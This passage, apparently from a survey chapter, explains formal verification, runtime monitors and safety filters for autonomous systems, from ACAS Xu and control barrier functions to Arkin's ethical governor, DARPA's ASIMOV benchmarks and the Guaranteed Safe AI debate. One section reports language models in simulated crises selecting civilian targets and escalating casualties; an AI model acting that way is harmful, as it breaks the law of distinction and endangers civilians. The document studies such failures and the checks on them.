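In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues proved under what conditions advice to climb or descend is safe, using an earlier version of the theorem prover behind the machine-checked RSS proof. Their model included the pilot's delay and the aircraft's acceleration, and assumed that the other aircraft would fly straight. They derived the positions and speeds at which following the advice would keep the two aircraft from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They compared the result with a version of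 the actual table and found states where its advice conflicted with the theorem. Some conflicts were harmless because later advice could still correct the course, and the group extended the proof to allow for this.

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns. Its table took up more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in a few megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It outputs a score for each of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

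Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier for these networks, in 2017. It extends the simplex method for linear constraints, which is unrelated to Sha's Simplex architecture, and splits a unit into cases only when it has to. The networks were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods had verified.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for Reluplex to check. One requires that the network not respond with "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost directly ahead and approaching head-on at high speed. Reluplex proved some of the properties and found counterexamples to others. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

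These checks are now routine. The 2026 competition included 186 problems about the ACAS Xu networks, each with a 116-second limit. Three tools solved all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and finding a counterexample in 47. A deliberately simple tool that one of the organisers wrote as a teaching example solved about half.

A counterexample is not necessarily dangerous. One property requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. A network that violates this property might do nothing worse than give unnecessary advice.

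Each property concerns a single piece of advice, so proving it does not show that the aircraft will stay apart, either. In 2022, five years after researchers began proving properties of these networks, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran examined what happens when an aircraft keeps following the networks' advice. They found cases that ended in a collision, even though they assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the advice and another aircraft that flew straight.

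### How far verification has come

The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the competition's main track, or 94%. The largest network, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. NVIDIA's driving model Alpamayo 1, released in January 2026, has about 10 billion, roughly 70 times as many as VGG-16 and 770,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. NVIDIA expects developers to distil it into smaller models for use in cars, so the difference in size may be smaller for the networks that run on board.

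A network's parameter count gives only a rough idea of how hard it is to verify. The winning tool answered all 194 questions about networks for databases and video streaming, the largest of which has 37 million parameters. These networks have at most 308 inputs, whereas VGG-16 has about 150,000. The same tool answered only 38 of 60 image-classifier questions, which were chosen partly because they were hard.

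A proof about a neural network covers only the inputs that someone has specified mathematically. The five inputs to ACAS Xu have physical meanings, so an engineer can describe "directly ahead and approaching" with a few inequalities. Nobody can write inequalities over pixels that pick out every image containing a pedestrian, so researchers instead check whether the network's answer for a particular image stays the same when the pixels change slightly.

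These changes can be very small. One group of networks in the competition recognises objects in indoor scenes, and the questions concern camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. The best tools answered 99 of 100 questions. Each answer covers every image within the range, but a camera on a moving car travels much further than that between frames.

Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe a classifier trained to withstand changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. It classified 57.7% of its test images correctly. For 34.6% of the test images, α,β-CROWN proved that the answer was correct and would stay the same under any such change. Ordinary networks classify over 95% of the same images correctly.

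The verifiers are themselves complicated programs. Eight of the 13 tools in the main track, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, though the winner did so only once. Many tools also analyse the network as if it used exact numbers, while in practice it runs on rounded ones, so a result very close to the limit can depend on the software that runs the network. The organisers want tools eventually to produce proofs that other software can check. Users would then have to trust only a simple checking program, which would apply Sha's principle to the verifiers. Such proofs would be useful for tools such as Vibecheck, which came second and was written in two months with an AI coding assistant.

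### Control barrier functions

Engineers can instead prove that a filter will correct the network's unsafe outputs, without proving anything about the network itself. The network can then be any size, because the proof has to hold for any output. Such a filter often makes only the smallest change needed to keep the action safe, whereas a Simplex system would switch to another controller.

A control barrier function is a formula *h* that assigns a number to every state. The set of states to be kept is the one where *h* is zero or more. For the car approaching a wall, *h* could be the distance left over after an emergency stop:

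*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*),

where *d* is the distance to the wall and *v*²/(2*b*) is the stopping distance, as before. With *b* again at 8 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 20 metres per second has an *h* of 10 metres when it is 35 metres from the wall.

The filter allows *h* to fall, but more slowly as it approaches zero. The condition on its rate of change is

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*kh*,

where the engineer chooses *k*. If the condition always holds, *h* can shrink towards zero but never becomes negative. For this car it limits the acceleration *u* to

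*u* ≤ *b*(*kh*/*v* − 1).

With *k* at 2 per second and the car still travelling at 20 metres per second, the acceleration limit at 50 metres is 12 metres per second squared, more than the car can manage, so the filter does nothing. At 35 metres the car may no longer accelerate. At 30 metres it must brake at 4 metres per second squared or harder, and at 25 metres it must brake at the full 8.

The filter then makes the smallest correction that satisfies the condition. If the network proposes accelerating at 1 metre per second squared when the car is 30 metres away, the filter changes the command to braking at 4. If the network proposes braking at 5, the filter leaves the command alone. When the action combines steering and braking, the filter looks for the permitted action *u* closest to the network's proposal *u*₀ by minimising |*u* − *u*₀|². For many vehicle models this is a quadratic program,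 a type of problem that computers can solve many times a second.

The proof requires a permitted action to exist in every state where *h* is zero or more. For the car, full braking always satisfies the condition. With several constraints, there may be no action that satisfies them all, for example if a second rule forbids hard braking because another car is close behind.

Finding a suitable function is also hard for complicated systems. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, note that traditional methods become impractical as the number of variables grows. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, point out that a system may be safe even if nobody can find a function that proves it.

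### Shields

Some rules concern sequences of events rather than distances. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues published *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, which describes how to build a filter, called a shield, from a rule in temporal logic.

The engineer supplies the rule and a simplified model with a finite number of states. A program then treats the problem as a game that the environment wins if the system breaks the rule. It first marks every state where the rule is broken. Next it marks every state from which the environment can force the system into a marked state, and it repeats this step until there are no more states to mark. The shield permits only actions that are certain to lead to unmarked states.

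A simplified version of one of their examples involves a water tank that holds 100 litres. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three steps. In temporal logic, with **X** meaning "at the next step", the rule is

**G** ( 0 < *level* < 100 ) ∧ **G** ( *switch* → **X** ¬*switch* ∧ **XX** ¬*switch* ).

While the valve is open, the level can rise by up to 2 litres per step, and the valve must stay open for three steps. Opening it at 95 litres breaks no rule immediately, but the shield blocks the action because the level could reach 101 litres before the valve may close again. At 93 litres the shield allows the valve to open, because the level cannot pass 99 litres in three steps.

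A shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions or replace the learner's choice when it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in simulations that included a robot on a grid, a self-driving car and the water tank. Shielded learners followed the rules both during and after training, while unshielded learners broke them as they explored. The shields generally did not slow learning, and in some tests the shielded learners improved faster.

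Those results depend on the model. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* that this kind of shielding assumes engineers already know how the system behaves. The number of states is also a problem in traffic. If each vehicle can have ten positions and ten speeds, a model of six vehicles has a trillion states.

### Certificates that come from data

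Engineers often lack a good enough model of the system for either method, so researchers have begun to derive safety guarantees from recorded data. A barrier certificate is similar to a control barrier function, but it is used to prove that a system with a given controller is safe, not to choose the system's actions.

Samari and colleagues distinguish guarantees by what they assume beyond the data. Some rely on a known limit to how fast a quantity can change. If a safety margin can change by at most 1 metre for every metre the car moves, and it is at least 2 metres at test points one metre apart, it must be positive everywhere between them. Others rely on the structure of the system. If stopping distance always increases with speed, a test at the highest speed covers all the lower ones. Both kinds can cover every case if the added assumption is true. Statistical guarantees require less knowledge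 of the system, but they give only a probability.

A proof for all cases shows that the system stays safe from every starting state in a given set, under every disturbance within given limits. A probability bound shows that the system stays safe with at least a certain probability if the disturbances, and sometimes the starting states, follow a certain distribution. The bound allows failures and does not identify when they will happen. A 1% chance of failure per trip becomes a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 independent trips. The bound may also stop applying if the distribution changes, for example when a car moves to a city with different traffic. In a military setting, an opponent could look for situations in which the system fails and create them.

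Cao and colleagues study a certificate *B* for systems with random disturbances. *B* is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. The chance that the system ever becomes unsafe is then at most *B*'s starting value. Suppose *B* starts at 0.02 and the system becomes unsafe with probability *p*. The average value of *B* is then at least *p*, because *B* is at least 1 in the unsafe cases. But the average cannot have risen above 0.02, so *p* is at most 0.02. A thousand runs from that state could include about 20 failures without contradicting the certificate.

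If *B* is a neural network, it may break the rule about its average in situations its training data did not cover. Cao and colleagues built a monitor that checks for evidence of this while the system runs. The simple version raises an alarm when *B* reaches 20 times its starting value, which happens in at most 5% of runs if the certificate is correct. This works poorly when *B* starts high. From 0.1 it would have to reach 2, and the system may already be unsafe at 1. An improved version gives more weight to sustained recent rises. In one test with a faulty certificate, the improved version's alarm rate exceeded 5% for 79% of the starting states, compared with 24% for the simple version.

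The 5% limit applies only to false alarms, not to missed dangers, and an alarm does not mean that danger is near. In one simulation, Cao and colleagues added a disturbance that made the certificate invalid. The monitor raised an alarm in 47% of runs, although the system did not become unsafe in any of them. In another simulation, 43% of runs became unsafe without intervention, and stopping at the alarm reduced this to 23%.

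They also tested the monitor on a robot arm controlled by a large pretrained network. They introduced faults, such as rotating the network's commands or pushing the arm, and counted how often the arm left its permitted workspace. Without the monitor, it left in 83 of 180 runs. When an alarm locked the arm's brakes, this fell to 19. Some of the remaining failures took only 35 to 39 steps, too few for the monitor to gather enough evidence. The figure of 19 comes from a setting that favours early alarms and raises the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the standard setting, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs.

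### Guarantees about averages

Huriot and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a predictor's past errors to set the margin on its next prediction. Their filter has a learned estimate of how safe each proposed action is and a learned backup controller. An ordinary filter of this kind switches to the backup when the estimate falls below a fixed threshold. Theirs raises the threshold based on how much earlier estimates overstated safety.

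The filter adjusts the margin, which is based on a percentile of past errors, as the system runs. In the simulated car test, the target was for 20% of estimates to overstate safety by more than the margin. The filter raises the percentile by 4 points after each estimate that does so and lowers it by 1 point after each one that does not, so the adjustments cancel out when one estimate in five exceeds the margin.

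The guarantee holds even when conditions change, unlike ordinary probability bounds. If the filter starts at its target, the share of misses over 1,000 steps will be within 1.7 percentage points of 20%. Over 100 steps, however, it could be as much as 17 points away, and the misses could all occur together at a difficult junction. A miss means only that a learned estimate was too optimistic compared with a later learned estimate, not that there was a collision. Huriot and colleagues call this a soft guarantee and do not claim that the backup controller is safe.

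In a simulated test of the filter, a car had to reach a series of goals without hitting obstacles, using only camera images. With no filter, the car spent 287 of every 1,000 steps in states that the learned estimate classed as unsafe. A fixed threshold reduced this to 140, and the adaptive filter, at its most cautious setting, reduced it to 20. The average number of goals reached per run also fell, from 5.9 with no filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the adaptive filter. The safety figures count steps classed as unsafe, not collisions. Because the same learned estimate also guided the filter, an error about an obstacle would affect both the car's behaviour and its score.

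## Laws of war and rules of engagement written as logic

Since the 2000s, researchers have tried to write parts of the laws of war as rules that a machine can check before it acts. Unlike the filters described so far, which keep distances, speeds and water levels within limits, these laws restrict attacks using terms such as "excessive" and "feasible" that no sensor can measure.

Three principles of international humanitarian law matter most here. Distinction allows forces to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require planners to do everything feasible to check the target and spare civilians, and to cancel the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) locates all three in Articles 51 and 57 of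 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Armed forces add rules of engagement, orders that state when, where and against whom they may use weapons. These can be stricter than the law but cannot permit what it forbids.

A program can look up some of what these rules require, but the rest needs judgement.

| Requirement | What a program can test | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Is the site on the protected list? | Is this person taking a direct part in the fighting? |
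| Proportionality | Is the estimate of civilian harm above a preset number? | Is that harm excessive for this advantage? |
| Precautions | Did someone confirm the target within the last hour? | Was a further check feasible? |
| Rules of engagement | Do the place, time and authorisation match the orders? | Does this behaviour show hostile intent? |

Several of the testable conditions combine into a short formula:

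attack(*x*) → in_zone(*x*) ∧ in_period(*x*) ∧ authorised(*x*) ∧ ¬near_listed_site(*x*).

An attack that fails any of the formula's four conditions is forbidden, but one that meets them all may still be unlawful, because the formula does not cover who is at the site or how many civilians would die. A checker that tests only the four conditions can therefore veto an attack but cannot establish that it is lawful.

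Distinction requires legal judgment as well as facts. Protocol I defines a civilian only as someone who does not belong to the armed forces or a similar group, and civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that civilians' use of AI in cyber operations strains one element of the test for direct participation, whether a person's act directly causes the harm. Under the Protocol, soldiers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. A program can apply that default, but somebody has to decide how much doubt triggers it.

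Even the protected-site list simplifies the law. One article of the Fourth Geneva Convention prohibits attacks on civilian hospitals in all circumstances, but under the next, a hospital can lose that protection if someone uses it for acts harmful to the enemy and ignores a warning to stop. A checker that treats every listed hospital as untouchable is stricter than the law, and a commander may well prefer that. Including the exception would require somebody to judge what counts as a harmful act.

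### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed the best-known design of this kind in a 2007 report. He called these first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" in the report's conclusions, which Schneier (2008) reproduced in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*. By 2009, Arkin and his colleagues had built a prototype in simulation with US Army funding. They called it an ethical governor, after the device that regulates a steam engine's speed.

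The governor checks every proposal to use lethal force. Each rule, or constraint, is either a prohibition or an obligation. It has a logical form for the machine, a plain-language description for the operator and a switch to turn it on or off. Constraints from the laws of war stay in the system from one mission to the next, and changing them requires two-key permission. Constraints from the rules of engagement apply to a single mission.

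The prohibition that protects cultural property, for example, has the form

target_identified ∧ near_cultural_landmark.

If both parts are true, the prohibition applies and the governor blocks the attack. With *F* as the set of active prohibitions and *O* as the set of active obligations, the full logical test is

passes(*a*) ↔ (nothing in *F* applies to *a*) ∧ (something in *O* applies to *a*).

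The second condition makes the governor stricter than a system that permits whatever nobody has forbidden. It requires a positive reason in the orders for any attack, so a governor with no rules would permit none. If somebody forgets to enter an obligation, the machine holds fire, but a forgotten prohibition may let it attack something it should have spared.

When a proposal fails the test, the governor suppresses it and the robot goes back to its mission. The governor also reports which constraint the proposal failed, so that the planning software or a human commander can look for an alternative.

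Arkin's team demonstrated this with a simulated unmanned aircraft whose controller proposed an attack on every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral inside the authorised zone. The cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the prohibition applied and the governor suppressed the attack.

In another scenario, an enemy convoy was near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition applied to the convoy itself, and the orders required the aircraft to engage enemy convoys. The governor then assessed proportionality using a table that rated the target's importance from 1 to 5 and the expected civilian harm as none, low, medium or high. The table permitted no harm for a target of importance 1, low harm for 2, medium harm for 3 or 4, and any level of harm for 5. The governor rejected every option that would have damaged the hospital or the apartment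 building and accepted one that could kill the people in the taxi.

The convoy had an importance of 2 on a five-point scale. At 1, the governor would have had to suppress the attack, because no option removed the risk to civilians entirely. A difference of one point therefore determined whether the people in the taxi could be put at risk. Arkin's team called the values in the table purely hypothetical, and described the importance of the targets as relatively low in one place and moderate in another.

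Arkin told Robohub that the logic in such systems "doesn't have to be deep" because in many cases the rules are so explicit. This was true in the funeral scenario, where the governor needed only a location and a prohibition. The decision about the taxi depended on the numbers in the table, which logic cannot supply. The simulation also identified the enemy for the governor in both scenarios. Arkin acknowledged that accurate identification in real combat was a major assumption of the research.

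### Model checking an agent's choices

Testing software in a few scenarios cannot show that it will follow its rules in every case. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues used model checking to address this problem in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. They adapted the idea of a governor to civil unmanned aircraft and built it into a rational agent, a program that chooses plans using explicit beliefs and goals.

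Their agent normally follows plans that engineers have already checked against the rules of the air. If those plans run out or stop working, it requests new ones from a separate planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the agent picks the plan whose worst violation is least serious. If two plans tie, it compares how many concerns each violates at each level of seriousness. The agent may break a rule when every alternative is at least as bad, which Arkin's prohibitions do not allow.

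Suppose the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. Turning left risks damaging the aircraft and the runway lights, turning right risks hitting a member of staff, and going straight risks hitting a manned aircraft. The policy ranks damage to the agent's own aircraft as 1, airport equipment as 2, people as 3 and manned aircraft as 4. The agent turns left because the worst possible result of that option has the lowest rank, 2.

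The proof concerned a different scenario, in which another aircraft approached head-on and did not give way as expected. The model checker explored every order in which the agent's plans could succeed or fail. Dennis and colleagues proved four properties, of which the last is

**G** ( **B** violates(*collision*) → **B** others_violate(*collision*) ).

**B** means "the agent believes". The formula means that whenever the agent believes its chosen plan risks a collision with an aircraft, it also believes that every plan it has not yet tried carries the same risk. The other three properties apply an equivalent condition to lesser concerns. Each check took less than half a minute and covered 54 states of the model. Dennis and colleagues left open whether the method would scale to larger problems.

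The proof relates the agent's choice to its beliefs, which may be wrong. In the runway example, the program concludes that all is well unless it believes the brakes have failed, so it would reach the same conclusion if the sensor failed and reported nothing. The agent also has to rely on the planner's labels, which the programmers wrote by hand in the prototype. A later version of the work, *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), includes this qualification in its main claim, that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs".

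The policy also comes from outside the agent. The printed program for the runway example lists the four ranks in reverse, with damage to the agent's own aircraft as the worst outcome and a collision with a manned aircraft as the mildest. This is probably a slip, since the agent turned left as intended. But an agent that used the printed numbers would continue towards the manned aircraft, because the policy would rank that plan as the most ethical. A model checker would miss the mistake if whoever wrote the properties to be checked had copied the ranking from the same list.

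A failed proof can also be informative. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) studies a robot that tries to stop people from walking into a hole. The robot simulates each action it could take, scores the result for each person (0 for safe, 4 for a collision, 10 for a fall into the hole) and chooses one of the least harmful actions. In earlier physical tests, with small robots in place of people, it always saved a single "person". When there were two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

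A model checker needs a finite number of states, so the team rebuilt the problem on a grid of 25 squares. They proved that the robot always reached its destination, but they could not prove that nobody fell in, because in some positions the hole lay between the robot and the person. They also proved that if the robot believed a person was in danger and believed it had a safe path to them, it never came to believe that the person had fallen in. This held for both people partly because, whenever both were in danger, the hole blocked the way to one of them, so the robot never had to choose between them.

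Model checking of this kind can reduce the gap between model and machine. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) describes a checker that examines the program code the agent will run in operation, rather than a separate model of the agent. It runs in advance, so it does not slow the agent down. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, applied model checking to a prototype that sorts actions into obligatory, permissible and forbidden, the categories Arkin's constraints also use.

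### A correct rule and an old list

Outdated records have contributed to real targeting errors. In a hypothetical case, a decision-support system rejects any proposed target within 500 metres of a site on its protected list, which dates from 1 March. On 5 March a clinic moves into an empty warehouse. On 10 March the software proposes a target 120 metres from the clinic and 900 metres from the nearest site on the list. The system compares 900 with 500, finds no violation and passes the proposal to an officer.

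The checker has done exactly what its specification requires. If *L* is the set of sites on the list, engineers can prove that every proposal *x* that gets through satisfies

distance(*x*, *s*) ≥ 500 m for every *s* in *L*.

The commander needs the same statement about *P*, the set of sites that are actually protected. That statement follows from the proof only if every site in *P* is also in *L*, which has not been true since 5 March. Checking the software more thoroughly would not reveal this, because the list is an input.

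The engineers could add a rule that rejects every proposal when the list is more than 24 hours old, which would have stopped this one. But a clerk could reissue the old list on 10 March with a new date, and the checker would accept it. Dating each entry would not help either, because the clinic has no entry. The system would need to record when somebody last surveyed each area for protected sites and reject proposals wherever that survey was too old. A program can enforce that rule, but if the surveys fell behind, it would reject everything, and commanders would face pressure to relax the time limit.

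Like the lane-change rule, this rule can still be audited. If the system logs the version of the list it used and the distance it calculated, an investigator can trace the error to the list rather than the arithmetic.

### Whether proportionality can be computed

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and critic of autonomous weapons, divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is how to carry out an attack while harming the fewest civilians. The hard problem is whether the military advantage justifies attacking at all. He argues that the hard problem has no objective measure and needs human judgement.

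Arkin's governor calculated which option would do the least harm, but it relied on a table that somebody had filled in beforehand to weigh military advantage against civilian lives. The two have no common unit, and the advantage of destroying a convoy depends on where it is going and what the commander plans to do next. Someone has to reduce all of that to one number on a five-point scale before the machine can use it.

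Some researchers who build military decision systems leave some ethical judgments to people. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes metrics for testing plans in simulation, but acknowledges that there may be no satisfactory way to weigh mission effects against estimated casualties. It leaves any principle without a workable metric to the commander. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) says that judging whether a response is proportionate depends on the current situation and will usually involve some form of human control.

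The US military has set limits on expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a more senior commander. These limits determine who must judge whether the harm is excessive. A strike below the limit may still be disproportionate if the target has little military value. Software can enforce such a limit exactly, and this is a better use of a number than Arkin's table because a person still makes the judgement.

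Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argues that a decision to kill requires a person who understands what is at stake and can answer for it, much as a trial requires a human judge. His objection would apply even to a machine that always got the answer right. The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly holds that the laws of war place obligations on people, who cannot transfer them to a machine. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have also affirmed that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons.

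Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) adds the practical concern that the opacity and unpredictability of autonomous weapons would make it difficult to hold operators or developers accountable. Written rules help with opacity, since investigators can use the log to see which constraint permitted an attack, but they can't determine from the log alone whether to blame the officer who launched the aircraft, the official who chose the numbers in the table or the clerk who didn't update the list.

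Arkin mainly replies that critics should compare machines with soldiers, who sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or a desire for revenge. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is more certain. He thinks it would save lives if it did better than people, even if it was not perfect. The Spokesman-Review's *Armed robots are on the horizon* reports that a US official argued similarly at the United Nations in 2026 that human judgement in armed conflict is often flawed.

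Arkin also tried to keep a person responsible. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype responsibility advisor for use before a mission. The governor's procedure allows lethal force only if somebody has assumed responsibility. An operator can override the governor, but Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that a message would then go to military lawyers for review. He hoped this would discourage soldiers from ordering illegal attacks. He also said that researchers got little or no feedback from the Defense Department after handing in such projects, and that he did not know whether it would use the design.

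The comparison with soldiers is reasonable, but Arkin's scenarios do not test it. A machine would have to identify people better than soldiers do, but the simulation supplied the identifications. The governor might still prevent some deliberate crimes because its prohibitions do not weaken with anger, although an angry operator could override them. The responsibility advisor lets investigators identify who accepted responsibility before take-off, but that person did not know about the taxi. Asaro's objection therefore still applies wherever the table determines the decision.

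### ASIMOV and the measurement of ethics

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has since turned to measuring how well autonomous weapons follow ethical norms. It issued its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), in January 2024 and announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales, that December (DARPA, 2024). Keller describes a two-phase, 24-month programme in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*.

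ASIMOV aims to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready a system is to deal with it. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, called this "wildly aspirational" and said that nobody yet knew whether it was possible. The programme does not build weapons or write the software that controls them.

Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026) published a detailed attempt at such a benchmark, *REBAR*. Several of them work at Kitware and Duality Robotics, and a Duality AI press release (2025) describes both companies' part in ASIMOV. REBAR starts from five principles, that a system should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It breaks these down into 43 attributes, then 121 behaviours, and finally 135 things that a simulator can record. The five principles don't include distinction or proportionality. In the test task, a drone had to find and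 report objects such as a mobile radar.

Each recorded item gets a difficulty score from 0 to 100. In an example about recognising vehicles, the score depends on the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. These conditions affect how well the drone can identify what it sees, which matters for distinction. But a clear view of a taxi beside a convoy would count as easy, even if it were hard to judge whether the taxi was a lawful target.

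REBAR's method of combining scores can also mislead anyone who looks only at the score, because failing an item can raise it. In a worked example, a drone faces three items with difficulties of 30, 50 and 80. If it passes all three, it scores 30, the lowest of the three difficulties, with 100% confidence. If it fails the easiest, REBAR leaves that item out and takes the lowest of the rest, so the score rises to 50 while the confidence falls to about 67%. Diller and colleagues chose this method to keep successes and failures separate.

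REBAR also uses a language model to turn written mission descriptions into simulator settings. This saves people from writing thousands of scenarios by hand, but a translation error could make the test differ from the one the user described.

### Language models as planners

Armed forces are also considering language models as advisers, and such a model follows the law only as far as its training and instructions make it. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, which newer models have since replaced, in 90 simulated crises. All three chose civilian targets and broke the principle of distinction at rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 selected 0.90. None of the models had been adapted for military use, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how adapted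 versions would behave.

A checker could have rejected those strikes in the simulation because Drinkall had already classified the targets. In an actual conflict, it would depend on a list somebody had made, as with the clinic. The models also chose actions with higher casualty scores as a crisis went on, averaging 16.5 in the early turns and 27.7 in the late ones. A limit of 30 per action would block the worst choices, but it would not stop a model from drifting towards the limit. To prevent that, somebody would have to write a rule for the whole campaign and decide how much total harm was acceptable.

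## Whether a proof can cover the open world

A proof about a machine starts from a description of its surroundings, such as how hard the car ahead can brake or which buildings are hospitals. Engineers can check most of that description on a test track. On a public road they cannot list everything a car will meet, and researchers disagree about how much a proof is worth there.

### The case for proof

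In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that developers of the most dangerous AI systems should have to give quantitative evidence that their systems are safe, as builders of aircraft and nuclear power plants do. They think tests alone cannot provide this, because testers may miss a failure and conditions may change. For example, a million safe miles are weaker evidence about the next million if other drivers become more aggressive around automated cars. As a comparison, they note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade.

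The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or proves an upper limit on the chance that it does not. The machine-checked proof of the following-distance rule is a small example. Its world model consists of equations of motion and braking limits, and its specification is that the cars never touch.

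For a complete automated vehicle, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a ranked rulebook for the scenarios that engineers have modelled and a smaller set of core rules for everything else. The world model would cover the car's own parts, other road users, the weather and the road. Onboard monitors would check whether the model's assumptions still held and hand over to a backup system if they did not. People are the hardest part to model, so the world model could list everything a pedestrian might do instead of predicting what one will do. The verifier would then have to prove that the car is safe for every action on the list.

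In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, began funding research on this design through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The plan was for AI systems to help experts write the world models and proofs, which otherwise take a lot of skilled labour.

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a narrower case. It starts with an operating-system kernel that engineers have proved free of certain faults, such as deadlocks, and adds sensors with known failure rates. A verified checker then enforces the RSS rules. If every layer works as assumed, the car should cause accidents only at a low, calculable rate. The bracketed words were added to the title after the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich suggested that people in this field state their assumptions openly and measure progress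 by how much they can reduce them.

### What the critics dispute

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. His example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make its software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing or about a short circuit in the computer. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and one analysis he cites attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore have cut the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

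Dickson considers automated vehicles a relatively simple case, yet no car comes with a proof that it will not crash. He also asks how anyone could confirm that a particular machine matches the one in the proof. For a car, that would mean rechecking the brakes, cameras and software after years of wear, repairs and updates. Other proposals in this field, such as proving that a strand of synthetic DNA is harmless, are much harder. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compares what that would take to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

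Dickson also says most advocates believe they can guarantee a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that this misreads the proposal, because a specification can limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the original proposal, adds that a model can be right without being exact. For example, "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" may be true even if nobody can predict the temperature. Such a model, called a sound overapproximation, includes everything that could happen and probably much that could not. The response also defends proofs that cover only a short period, after which the system must pass another check or switch to a safe mode. For a car, a proof covering a few seconds can be enough if the car is always still able to stop at the end of that period.

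A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* dismissed the idea that such models could be both sound and useful. Pedestrians illustrate the difficulty. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour takes about 2.2 seconds to stop if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared. Someone running at 5 metres per second covers 11 metres in that time. If the model assumes that any pedestrian might run into the road at that speed, it will seldom be wrong, but the car will have to slow down for anyone within 11 metres of its path. If the model assumes a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, the distance falls to about 3 metres and the car can drive almost normally, but the proof no longer covers a child who runs.

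The same critic approved of monitoring but thought a real guarantee would make it pointless. That goes too far, because a guarantee with conditions is more useful if the car can tell when the conditions no longer hold. But the car may find out too late, since it may not discover that the road is icy until it brakes.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a way to include doubts about the model in the guarantee. If the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a system proved safe in the model for *n* steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

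(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

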